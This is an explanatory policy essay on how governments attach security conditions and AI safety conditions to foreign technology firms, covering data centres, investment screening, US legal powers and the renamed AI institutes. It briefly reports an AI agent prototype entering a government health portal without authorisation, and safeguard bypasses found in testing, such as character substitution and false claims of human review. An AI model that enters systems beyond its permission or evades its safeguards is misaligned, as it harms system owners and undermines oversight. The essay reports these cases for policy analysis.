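# Security conditions and safety conditions on foreign technology firms

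## Two kinds of condition and the harms they are meant to prevent

Governments often attach conditions when a foreign technology company wants to sell, build or operate on their territory. Many of these conditions grew out of distrust of the company's home state. The host state, which sets the conditions, fears that another government could pressure the company to copy the records of the host's citizens, listen in on its telephone networks or switch off a service it depends on. A security condition is meant to stop a foreign state from using a firm to reach the host's data, networks or infrastructure.

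Artificial intelligence has raised a different worry, that a model itself will do harm, for example by coaching someone through building a weapon or by breaking into a computer system that nobody asked it to enter. A safety condition is a requirement meant to reduce harm from the behaviour or capabilities of an AI model, whoever owns it. Governments have long experience with security conditions and very little with safety conditions. People disagree about whether the arrangements made for security conditions could also be used for safety conditions, and much of the disagreement is about how different the two kinds of harm are.

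The words "safety" and "security" do not reliably distinguish the two kinds of condition. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), a paper on terminology, follows engineering usage and separates them by intent, defining safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate attack. This is sensible for engineers, but it does not match the conditions that governments write. An engineer might treat a criminal's use of a chatbot for help with a weapon as a security problem, because the harm is intended. A rule that makes developers test for that capability is still a safety condition, because the danger lies in what the model can do and would be the same if no foreign state were involved. Politicians also tend not to separate the two terms. In November 2026 Australia's government announced a single set of "AI safety and security protections", summarised in *Mandatory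 AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman.

### How governments attach conditions

Governments usually impose security conditions through investment screening, in which they review a foreign purchase or project before it goes ahead and can refuse it, or approve it with conditions. In Australia, the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB) consults the intelligence services and others, then advises the Treasurer, who decides. Mondaq's *Entering Australia's defence market*, a guide for investors, describes the case of Hanwha, a South Korean defence group that wanted to raise its stake in the shipbuilder Austal from 9.9% to 19.9%. Hanwha waited ten months for a decision, compared with the standard 30 days. The reported conditions, none of which concerns the quality of Austal's ships, restrict Hanwha's access to sensitive information, set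 strict terms for board appointments and cap any further increase in its shareholding.

A government that wants continuing control can ask for a mitigation agreement, which binds a firm to accept controls in exchange for permission to proceed with a deal or service the government considers a security risk. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can require a company to appoint a security officer, seat a security director or observer on its board, and admit inspectors and outside auditors. It can also make the foreign investor entirely passive by having a proxy holder or trustee represent it in the company's governance. CFIUS expects the people in these posts to be available to government monitors without anyone else from the company present, and to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest of the United States.

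Canada reached a comparable settlement in March 2026 with TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Joly's statement on the outcome of the further national security review* (2026), the app's Canadian company committed to putting security gateways in front of Canadian users' data, and an independent monitor will continuously check the controls on access. The company also promised stronger protections for minors. These have no obvious connection with any foreign state, so the conditions already go slightly beyond the national security concern that prompted them.

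In vendor inspection, the host state examines a supplier's code, equipment and engineering, or supervises others who do. Britain arranged this for the Chinese network-equipment maker Huawei at a dedicated evaluation centre. Inspectors look for back doors and for careless engineering that a hostile state could exploit.

### Models, compute and tests

Safety conditions use their own terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. According to Piper Alderman, Australia's government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". That description is too vague for a company's lawyers to tell whether the rules cover their client.

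Regulators looking for a sharper test have turned to compute, the chips and data centres on which companies train and run AI models. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, measures compute in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) explains that regulators can act on the amount of compute in advance, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. By 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP was emerging as the standard threshold above which a training run would get extra scrutiny. Compute is a crude proxy for a model's abilities, since better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it.

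Model evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves by running it on tasks. An evaluator might give the model a deliberately vulnerable server to see whether it breaks in, or ask for help with a dangerous pathogen to see whether it refuses. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, public bodies that run such tests on frontier models. An evaluator needs access to the model but not to the data centre, and the developer can often provide that access from another continent.

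### One data centre, two officials

Suppose a foreign company wants to build and run a 100-megawatt AI data centre in a middle-sized country. It would store data for local businesses and public agencies, run its own frontier model for them, and perhaps train the next model there too. Its parent company is based in a state that the host country distrusts. ByteDance has proposed a data centre of this size in New South Wales or Victoria, and the project has reportedly faced more than a year of scrutiny by Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board, according to Mondaq's *Foreign Investment In Australian Data Centres* (2026).

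The 100-megawatt site has enough power for a significant training run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it could hold about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Running at 40% of their rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks. But Belfield projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, fifty times as much as this site has. Within a few years, then, the host may well be running models that the company trained elsewhere.

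The host government has reasons to approve the project. Many governments regard dependence on data centres abroad as a loss of sovereignty, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* cites India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan as examples. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), calls data centre investment essential to national security as well as to productivity. The government therefore asks two officials what it would take to approve the project.

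The security official thinks about the parent company and the government behind it. Mike Burgess, who heads the Australian intelligence agency ASIO, has described the fear in public. A foreign state covertly acquires control of a data centre, and with it physical or virtual access to whatever is inside, according to HeadTopics' *ASIO Chief Warns Data Centres Face Foreign Interference as Lobbying Surges*, an aggregator's copy of a newspaper report. Against that, the official would ask for four things:

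- Customers' data stay on machines in the host country, where its courts and police can reach them.
- Anyone with administrator rights or a key to the server halls first passes a background check by the host's security service.
- The site logs every login and every transfer of data, in a form that the company cannot edit, and an outside monitor reads the logs.
- The parent company may collect its profits, but it may not choose the security staff, log in remotely or install software that nobody independent has reviewed.

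These measures only work together. Storing data locally does little to protect it if an engineer at headquarters can log in from abroad, and logs help only if someone reads them.

The safety official wants to talk about the model, and would ask much the same of a company from a friendly country:

- Independent evaluators test the model before release, for dangerous capabilities and for how it behaves when it works unsupervised.
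- The company reports serious incidents to the government within a fixed time, including those that happen during training.
- The company publishes a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do when a test turns up something bad, and then keeps to it.
- A regulator can delay a release until the tests and safeguards satisfy it.

The first three resemble duties in Australia's November proposals, but the power to delay is not among the six duties that Piper Alderman lists. It is closer to what Belfield called release gate regulation, in which a regulator decides whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model based on independent tests, and can send the developer back for more tests, safeguards or training.

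In practice, these two officials may work in different parts of government. For example, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* gives the Department of Home Affairs the lead on national security policy for AI and assigns a separate AI Safety Institute to monitor and test what models can do.

| | Security condition | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what the host fears | A foreign state that acts through the firm | The model: what it can do for a user, and what it does unprompted |
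| Where the harm falls | On the host's data, networks and infrastructure | Anywhere, including countries that never dealt with the firm |
| Whether nationality matters | Yes, it is the reason for the condition | No, a model from an ally can do the same damage |
| What inspectors examine | Ownership, staff, buildings, equipment, code and access logs | Behaviour under test, the developer's safeguards, incident records |
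| What counts as success | The foreign state has no usable way in | Serious harm stays unlikely wherever the model runs |
| What happens on failure | Penalties, tighter controls, a forced sale or expulsion | More tests, a delayed or withdrawn release; no recall once copies are public |

This contrast is somewhat overstated in places. Screening regimes also apply to investors from friendly states, though less strictly. Mondaq's defence guide says that American and British investors generally have an easier time. Security oversight can also continue after approval, since Australia's Treasurer keeps a last-resort power to add conditions or force a sale if a new risk emerges. Still, a security official can describe what blocking a route to harm would involve, while a safety official can only report that the tests found nothing alarming and may still doubt whether they were adequate.

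### What a refusal settles

If the host turns the company away, it resolves nearly all of the security official's concerns, because the parent has no building in the country, no staff there to instruct and no customer files on its machines. Some exposure may remain through the company's apps, which the host can deal with separately.

The safety official has gained much less, because the company can train and run the same model in another country. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are in effect the model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, including people in the host state. Chinese developers have released a great deal of their work this way. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026) reports that Chinese labs supply practically all of the current open-weight language models. It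 also cites traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that Chinese models had handled more than 30% of what American companies sent through it in every week since February. OpenRouter carries only a small part of American AI use, so this figure is not a national market share, but it does show that American companies are using Chinese models in quantity while the two governments trust each other very little.

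China could cut off the supply. The same digest relays a Reuters report that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Beijing would make that choice, and a host's decision about a data centre would not affect it.

A host country can more easily keep out a model that stays on the company's own servers. If it also blocks the online service, it protects its residents from some local harms, such as bad medical advice, but not from a pathogen that somebody abroad makes with the model's help.

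Refusal may even deprive the safety official of a means of oversight. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* raises the idea that data centre operators could keep records, verify what AI companies have promised about their use of compute, and enforce regulations. A host country can put pressure on an operator within its borders much more easily than on one it has turned away. The benefit is uncertain in this example, because the operator and the AI company are the same firm, so an outsider would have to check the records. If the company trains its models elsewhere, the records will also leave out the training, which is the most important part.

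Meeting safety conditions also does not guarantee security. A company can pass every safety evaluation and still hand over customer files when its home government asks for them.

### Risks that belong on both lists

A few harms, such as the theft of model weights, would concern both officials. A thief who copies the weights has the model without the developer's monitoring and can often retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The security official would see this as espionage, possibly inside a building he approved, while the safety official would see it as an uncontrolled release. Both would want vetted staff, access logs and well-defended servers. The duties that Australia proposes for all frontier companies include security controls.

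Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company guarded its model weights well enough to reach the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders, but stopping a capable state would take the fourth or fifth. His judgement is two years old and may no longer hold.

The two officials agree most about weight theft when the host trusts the company. If an American developer trains a model in Australia, both officials want to keep a third state from stealing the weights. If the developer comes from a state the host distrusts, that state's government may be able to get the weights by asking the developer for them, which physical security at the data center cannot prevent.

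A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks is a capability, so safety officials test for it, but defence ministries care about it just as much. Belfield attributed the early wave of frontier AI regulation to governments' fear that coming systems would help malicious actors make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. By mid-2026 governments were turning to nationality rules to address this risk. According to ASPI, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals in June from using Fable and Mythos, two models from the American developer Anthropic, and later lifted the controls on Fable. Beijing held talks about restrictions partly because it feared that an adversary would use Mythos to exploit software flaws against Chinese interests.

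A rule like the American one keeps a capability away from some users but does nothing about misuse by those who still have access. A government can also hardly choose which models to restrict unless someone has evaluated them, so even a security official who cares only about foreign states needs the evaluation results that a safety official would ask for.

The most awkward case to classify is an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on computers over many steps) that enters a host's systems without any state directing it. An OpenAI prototype entered an Australian government health-statistics portal this way in June 2026, during training. The harm is clearly a matter for the security official because an outsider got into government files, but the cause is a matter for the safety official because no foreign government wanted the files.

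The security official's four demands would do little against such an agent. Local storage does not help when the agent operates where the data are stored. Background checks and limits on the parent company address disloyal people, and nobody here was disloyal. Logs at the developer's end might show the agent's outgoing traffic, if someone is looking for it.

Testing and incident reports are more likely to help, at least by shortening the time before the victim finds out. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the government's consultation on data centres asked for mandatory assurance and incident reporting for high-risk agent training and evaluation that takes place in Australia or uses infrastructure there. However, a rule tied to Australian infrastructure would not reach the developer of an agent run from a data centre overseas.

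### Where the views divide

People on every side can cite these overlaps as support. Some think governments should keep security rules out of AI safety, because suspicion of a foreign state is a poor basis for judging a model. Others think that security law, with its binding agreements and standing monitors, can also impose safety conditions. Still others want safety duties to bind every developer regardless of nationality, so the data centre in the example would be subject to the safety official's list even if a local family owned it. The three views differ on questions of law, inspection and political support.

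CFIUS may impose mitigation measures only after determining that other laws do not adequately address a national security risk and that the measures will resolve it. The risk must also arise from the transaction under review. A model's behavior may count as such a risk when the foreign owner influences it, but this is much less clear when the model would behave the same under any owner.

Inspectors who are good at finding back doors in routers know how to read code and trace logins. Whether those methods reveal anything about how an AI model will behave in untested situations is a technical question that the company's goodwill does not settle.

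Safety conditions may attract less political support than security conditions. A government can easily justify security conditions to a parliament when they protect against a named foreign adversary. But many of the leading frontier developers are American, so a middle-sized ally of the United States that sets safety conditions will mostly be setting them for companies from the country it relies on for its defence.

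## The view that security rules should not be used for AI safety

People who want governments to keep security rules out of AI safety make two independent claims. The practical claim is that agreements and inspections designed to guard against a hostile state would do little to protect against a dangerous model. The political claim is that using them would be illegitimate or harmful even if they worked, because national security leaves decisions to a few officials who rarely have to explain themselves. The best arguments for both claims come from people writing mostly about other subjects, so some apply to AI safety conditions better than others.

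### Why a security agreement depends on trust

The US Department of Justice negotiates and polices mitigation agreements for CFIUS and for Team Telecom, a committee that advises the American telecoms regulator on foreign-owned licence holders. The department can usually find terms that deal with the risk, but it first has to believe that the company will keep them. In July 2020 John Demers, who then ran the department's National Security Division, told a conference on foreign investment that if officials have reason to expect a breach, they will block the transaction rather than sign and hope that monitoring catches every violation. Officials might distrust a company because it has broken agreements before, because a government they distrust owns it, or because its home government is not subject to the rule of law and can force it to break its word.

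His example was the American subsidiary of China Telecom, a Chinese state-owned company that had signed a mitigation agreement in 2007. In April 2020 the government recommended that the regulator revoke its licences because the company had failed to comply with the agreement and had misstated where it stored American records. Officials saw no point in adding terms because they did not expect the company to follow them.

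On this reasoning, the firm is a channel through which a foreign state might reach the host country. Each term in the agreement restricts the channel or helps the government detect its use. When the government cannot trust the firm to report honestly, it closes the channel altogether.

Suppose the company in the 100-megawatt data centre example deserves the host's complete trust and meets all four of the security official's demands. It trains a model there and discovers only afterwards that the model is very good at finding flaws in software. It releases the model anyway, believing its safeguards are good enough, and a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The company has not broken any of its promises, because they covered access to the building and the data, and the harm came from the product.

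A government that trusts a firm can expect it to keep its promises, but those promises may not cover the right things, and the firm may not understand its own model. A government that relies on trust may also scrutinize the wrong firms, since it asks least of companies from friendly countries. OpenAI, whose prototype got into the health-statistics portal, comes from Australia's main ally.

The broad version of the practical claim fails, because nothing in the form of a mitigation agreement prevents it from containing a safety condition. Demers said that there is no standard mitigation agreement, that his department tailors terms to each transaction, and that it may seek to revise them when technology changes. Its site visits can last several days and include demonstrations of the relevant technology, with outside specialists present. A government could therefore write model evaluations into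 an agreement, and a company that released an untested model would then be in breach.

But American law also requires such agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Nobody can verify a promise that a model will never do serious harm, so the agreement would have to consist of procedures that a monitor can verify, such as running a set of tests and sending in the results before release. Its value would depend on how good the tests were. A government would also have to revisit the terms far more often than it has been used to. Thirteen years passed between China Telecom's agreement and the recommendation to revoke its licences, while developers now replace their best models within months.

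The practical claim is strongest for companies that the host government distrusts. Demers's department does not rely on monitoring to contain such a company, because it can block the deal instead, which removes most of the danger. A safety official gains far less from a refusal, as the data centre example showed. Security agreements therefore work best with firms that the host already trusts, and they give it almost no control over developers it has turned away.

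### What calling something a security issue does

The political claim draws heavily on a theory from international relations. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish scholar Ole Wæver argued that "security" is a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. By calling a development a security problem, a state's representative claims for the state a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver developed the idea from the Cold War, when governments in Eastern Europe treated nearly all social contact with the West as potentially dangerous. He thought improvement there depended on "less security, more politics!"

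Scholars call this move securitisation. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) summarises a stricter test for it, which Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. Someone must identify a threat to the survival of a state or a community, emergency action must follow, and the people taking it must break free of rules that normally bind them. An audience must also accept that the threat justifies going beyond the rules. The book describes security as "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics", and Wæver generally prefers to return issues to ordinary public debate.

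By that test, most investment screening is not securitisation. CFIUS works under a statute, bargains with companies' lawyers and reports to Congress, and it can ask for a security officer without anyone declaring an emergency. But as in Wæver's cases, few people take part and outsiders see little. Demers mentioned fines of $1 million and $750,000 that CFIUS had imposed for breaches, but said he could not offer specific details. This secrecy may do little harm when a breach concerns one company's access controls. After an AI incident, though, other developers need to hear about the flaw because their own models may have it too.

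Wæver also doubted that it made sense to describe environmental damage as a security threat, as politicians and activists had begun to do. This case resembles AI safety more closely than the Cold War does. Security policy deals with one actor trying to impose its will on another, whereas environmental damage is generally unintentional. The security label also invites centralised responses like those of military and intelligence bodies. Wæver quotes Richard Moss, who thought such responses unsuited to most environmental problems. And people who look for threats from abroad tend to overlook their own country's contribution to the damage.

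These objections apply unevenly to AI. An agent that enters a government portal by accident has no hostile state behind it, but a group that asks a model for help with a pathogen does have hostile intentions. Central control is also more plausible than it was for pollution, because only a few companies train frontier models. The warning about looking abroad applies best, because a government that concentrates on foreign developers it distrusts can easily miss a dangerous model that its own companies built or its agencies bought from an ally.

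Taureck would say that securitisation theory cannot show that governments should leave AI safety out of security policy. In her account, analysts use it to trace what happens when someone treats an issue as a security threat, and whether anyone should do so is a separate question. Scholars have not settled that question, and Nyman, in *What is the value of security*, describes a continuing debate over how far security is a good. Wæver himself, in a later passage that Taureck quotes, accepted that an analyst might occasionally have to use "the dubious instrument of securitisation" to limit insecurity and violence.

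There is also a practical argument for using the security label. Wæver's chapter cites Buzan's point that national security has enormous power to mobilise people, which is why environmentalists wanted the label. A government that cannot otherwise get safety conditions through parliament may reasonably want it for the same reason. The theory is a good reason to watch for secrecy and misplaced blame, but it does not show that a safety condition in a security agreement is illegitimate.

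### Secret criteria and the June 2026 order

The American order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models provides a stronger argument about legitimacy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank, treats the order as a sign that governments are securitising frontier AI. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order in a letter three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order was difficult to comply with, the company suspended access for all its customers.

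The government referred to technologies essential to national security. It also disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak is a safety defect, but the government responded with a rule about nationality.

Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order under which developers can voluntarily let the government preview certain models before any other partner sees them. The threshold for which models are covered is classified. Hurel objects that a narrow group now decides who may use frontier models and on what terms, using criteria that outsiders cannot see. She lists the renaming of AI safety institutes among the signs of the same shift. She also worries about the companies' independence, because without a shared standard each developer bargains with the government alone. A developer that Washington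 has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse.

A supporter of security powers could draw a different lesson from this episode, since a single letter was enough to take a model with a suspected flaw off the market. That is an advantage if the flaw was serious, but people outside the government and the company had no good way to judge whether it was. A group of technology and security executives signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

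Hurel accepts that frontier models warrant security attention in some respects and that some decisions will remain classified. As a contrast, she points to the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under powers set out in a published law. She proposes published criteria for triggering a review and limits on the duration and scope of government access.

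Her argument therefore counts against secret criteria more than against security institutions. It also concerns a government restricting its own company's exports, so it is only indirect evidence about how a host state would treat a foreign developer. A host could publish its conditions, the reasons for them and the general test results, while withholding the exact prompts that got a model to help with a weapon. An ordinary safety regulator would also want to keep those prompts secret. The objection still applies to any host that publishes almost nothing, as security agencies usually do, because the public cannot debate whether safety conditions are strict enough without knowing what they are.

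### Security as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) raises a different danger, that talk of national security weakens safety rules. He coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to win the AI race and so become more secure. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, for instance, he said that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, without "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws might undermine national security, and Google asked it to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked for regulatory barriers to rapid deployment to be removed, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful systems quickly.

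Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though the evidence is less direct because policy discussions there are closed. China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

These examples show that politicians and companies use the argument, but not how often it succeeds. Abiri calls it nearly irresistible but also reports a case in which it failed. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The House passed the moratorium, but it never became law.

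Abiri's conclusion also makes it harder to argue that safety and security should be kept apart. He thinks that AI poses real security problems and that solving them requires stronger regulation, because a race without safeguards spreads cyberattack tools and bioweapon knowledge to everyone, including adversaries. He disputes the claim that speed brings security, so a government could accept everything he says and still put safety conditions into a security agreement.

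The objection holds only as a warning about tactics. If a minister defends safety conditions only as protection against a rival power, a company can reply that the conditions slow down the side the minister wants to win. This reply is strongest when the company comes from an allied country, as many leading developers do. A minister who has also argued that models can harm the public has an answer that holds whichever side is ahead.

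### Harms that do not threaten a state

A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice may injure many people without endangering any government. Wæver defined a security problem as something that can undercut the political order within a state. Bad medical advice, discrimination in hiring and companion apps that harm teenagers would almost never qualify. Officials who select risks by their importance to national security have little reason to look for such harms. They may even neglect dull problems within their own field. Hurel fears that attention to frontier models will distract from basic cybersecurity, such as proper authentication and protection against phishing.

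Security reviews do sometimes reach further, as Canada's did when TikTok promised more protection for minors. A government could also broaden its definition of security to cover any harm on a large enough scale. But Wæver warned that a concept of security that includes every political goal no longer helps anyone decide what is urgent.

Part of the difficulty is staff and priorities. *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements* (2020), a law firm's note on Demers's speech, cites a Senate subcommittee report on Chinese telecoms companies in the United States, which found that officials had "exercised minimal oversight" of the risks because they lacked resources and legal powers. Demers's department has since expanded its monitoring team. But these officials' job was to prevent foreign control of telephone networks, and an office that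 struggled with that is unlikely to find time to check a chatbot's medical advice unless a law gives it the duty and the staff to do so.

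## The view that security law can carry safety conditions

People who would use security law for AI safety think governments should start with the institutions they already have. Few countries have a regulator for frontier models, but the offices that police foreign ownership already exist, though they may be short of staff. Security agencies can already compel companies to hand over information. They have staff cleared to read secrets, buildings where secrets can be stored safely, and long experience with firms that resent inspection. Passing a new law and setting up a regulator could take years, and developers would release many more models in the meantime.

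Security agencies already have reason to care about models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Governments also worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Testing for these dangers often requires secrecy. An evaluator who asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer is right, and American law restricts access to that knowledge. Evaluators may also want a copy of the model without its safeguards, to see everything it can do. Thieves would value such a copy highly, so it should be kept somewhere more secure than an ordinary office.

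### What existing American law reaches

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, surveyed the powers that the American government could use without new legislation. The study defines oversight as tracking and licensing both the hardware for making frontier systems and the creation of those systems, and licensing their release. It concludes that existing law cannot support all of this. It ranks eleven groups of powers by their likely usefulness and deliberately includes some far-fetched ones. The study was written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, so its guesses about what a government would do may not apply to the present administration.

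The Defense Production Act (DPA) offers the strongest support for this view. This Korean War law lets the president influence domestic industry for the sake of national defence, a term that Congress has repeatedly widened. Biden's order apparently relied on a section that lets the president collect information from companies. It made developers of powerful models report on their training runs, on how they protected model weights, and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Commerce Department was demanding reports by the end of January 2024, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. So for about a year, a security statute carried a safety condition that bound American companies nobody suspected of serving a foreign state. The condition was modest, though, because a company could comply by reporting its test results, even if they were alarming.

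The government could conceivably use the DPA more boldly, for example by allocating scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety requirements. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the study describes this use as unlikely.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends controlled software or data abroad, or shows it to a foreigner inside the United States. The department can act by letter, without first writing a regulation. In August 2022 it sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter that immediately restricted sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The study predicted new uses of these powers for AI in the near future, and in June 2026 the department used them to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

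These controls generally do not apply to software published without restrictions, so they do little about open-weight models. A government that tried to forbid publication would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, because courts struck down similar limits on encryption software in the 1990s. But model weights may be easier to restrict than other code, because they instruct a computer and humans cannot read them.

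For a host state that deals with foreign firms, the most relevant American statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president has declared an emergency that arises wholly or substantially abroad, he can regulate transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. The study suggests that he could require foreign companies to follow safety and security measures before they sell AI models or subscriptions in the United States, which would be a true safety condition on market access. But the act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether this exemption would cover transfers of model weights.

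CFIUS ranks only sixth in the study. It can keep a foreign investor out of an American AI company, which helps keep the company's technology within reach of American rules. Presidents had blocked six deals on its advice since 2012, all involving Chinese investors. But according to the study, the government is unlikely to use CFIUS to track or license frontier models directly. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to govern model behaviour through investment screening, at least in the United States, which has the best-known screening system.

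Two of the five most promising groups of laws are not security laws. One lets the government attach conditions to its contracts, which could forbid suppliers to release a large model until outside experts had certified it. Courts would probably uphold safety conditions on contracts, but a company could avoid them by giving up federal money. Under the other, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could treat careless development as an unfair business practice. The FTC has settled data security cases on terms that included outside audits and, in a few cases, the deletion of models. Commentators have called its powers an "awkward tool" for dangers such as weapons development. The study rates the remaining statutes, which cover subjects such as atomic secrets, dangerous pathogens and copyright, as less promising.

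### Whether a president can order tests

In spring 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities, the Trump administration considered a system for reviewing models before release. In *Kicking the Tires*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded that the president probably could not make such a review compulsory. Dean Ball is a former White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas. They quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably not accept stretching either law far enough to subject American companies to a review system.

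They took the Defense Production Act (DPA) more seriously. It lets the president prioritise defence contracts, subsidise critical production and gather information. But people usually understand the information power as a right to take testimony and inspect a firm's books, records and property to find weak points in its supply chains. Giving the government a model to test does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

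This conflicts less than it seems to with the Institute for Law and AI's study, which called the public arguments against Biden's reporting rule "legally dubious". A company that must report the results of its own tests hands over information, whereas one that must submit its model hands over the product itself. The study also conceded that continuing use of the information power in peacetime was unusual, and said that no known lawsuit had tested the rule. Ball and Frazier read the power more narrowly, but nobody on either side thinks that a president can build a full licensing system without Congress.

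The DPA is also an unreliable way to protect safety, because a law that can impose restrictions on a developer may also override the restrictions the developer sets itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes a February 2026 meeting at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The act is also temporary, and the extension then in force ran only to September 2026, according to Lawfare.

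Ball and Frazier proposed that developers voluntarily give a model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, for two or three weeks of testing before general release. If CAISI found that the model endangered important computer systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's director would then decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, the director could draw on an existing fund to help hospitals, local governments and others look for and repair weaknesses.

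Companies would have a reason to agree, since none of them wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping a federal test. The plan would give defenders time to prepare without requiring the developer to change the model. That makes sense for software flaws, which people can patch, but it would help much less with biological weapons, because nobody can prepare a population against a new pathogen in three weeks.

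### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. When the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute that February, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

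The British institute continued to work on loss of control. ASPI's *Cyber & Tech Digest* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 the institute's experts warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham responded by calling for global guardrails. A safety institute could have given the same warning, but a prime minister may listen more readily to a security body, particularly in a month when a cyberattack had locked benefit claimants out of government systems.

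When the American institute became CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). His phrase is a reason to doubt that the security label will win over opponents of regulation, because he was criticizing the label as a pretext. CAISI nevertheless describes its testing as national security work.

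It is harder to tell which subjects CAISI gave up, but the public can no longer see some of its findings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report in La Nación, reports that the centre no longer publishes its research and that members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped issuing reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then the government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

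The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it money and influence. The centre has the most relevant expertise of any American body, but little of the institutional strength that makes security agencies attractive.

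### Testing by agreement

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with their developers. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and it later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow it to evaluate models before and after release.

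By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers often supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. The strongest practical evidence for the security route is that five companies let a government body examine some of their most sensitive products when no law required them to.

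Outsiders cannot tell from the count how many models changed as a result, but at least one evaluation led to fixes. SecureWorld reports that the centre's earlier work with Anthropic found ways past the company's safeguards, such as substituting characters in a request or falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, and that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

President Trump set out a second voluntary arrangement in writing in June 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an earlier draft, from May, with a 90-day window for government access before release. Trump called off the signing of that draft about three hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that voluntary review was the upper limit of this administration's AI policy.

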